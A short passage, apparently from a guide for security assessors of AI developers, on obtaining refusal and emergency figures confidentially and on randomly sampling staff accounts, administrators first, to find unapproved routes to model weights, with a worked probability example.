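A developer probably won't publish its refusal and emergency figures, and it can reasonably argue that publishing a very low refusal rate would encourage an attacker. It has much less reason to withhold the figures from an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the developer doesn't collect them, the assessor should record that as a finding, since the developer could produce most of them from the gate's log.

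The assessor should also test some answers directly, for example by choosing staff accounts at random and tracing, with the developer's help, whether each could get a readable copy of the weights without another person's approval, including through a job or a password reset. If a share q of accounts can, the chance that n random accounts include at least one is about 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At the invented developer, 218 of 900 employees had such a route, so q is 0.24 and checking 11 accounts would find at least one 95% of the time. If only nine of the 900 had one, the assessor would need to check about 255 accounts for the same chance. Random checks are good at detecting widespread access, as at a developer that has never counted its effective access, but they easily miss a handful of powerful administrators. The assessor should therefore check every administrator account first and take the random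 sample from everyone else.
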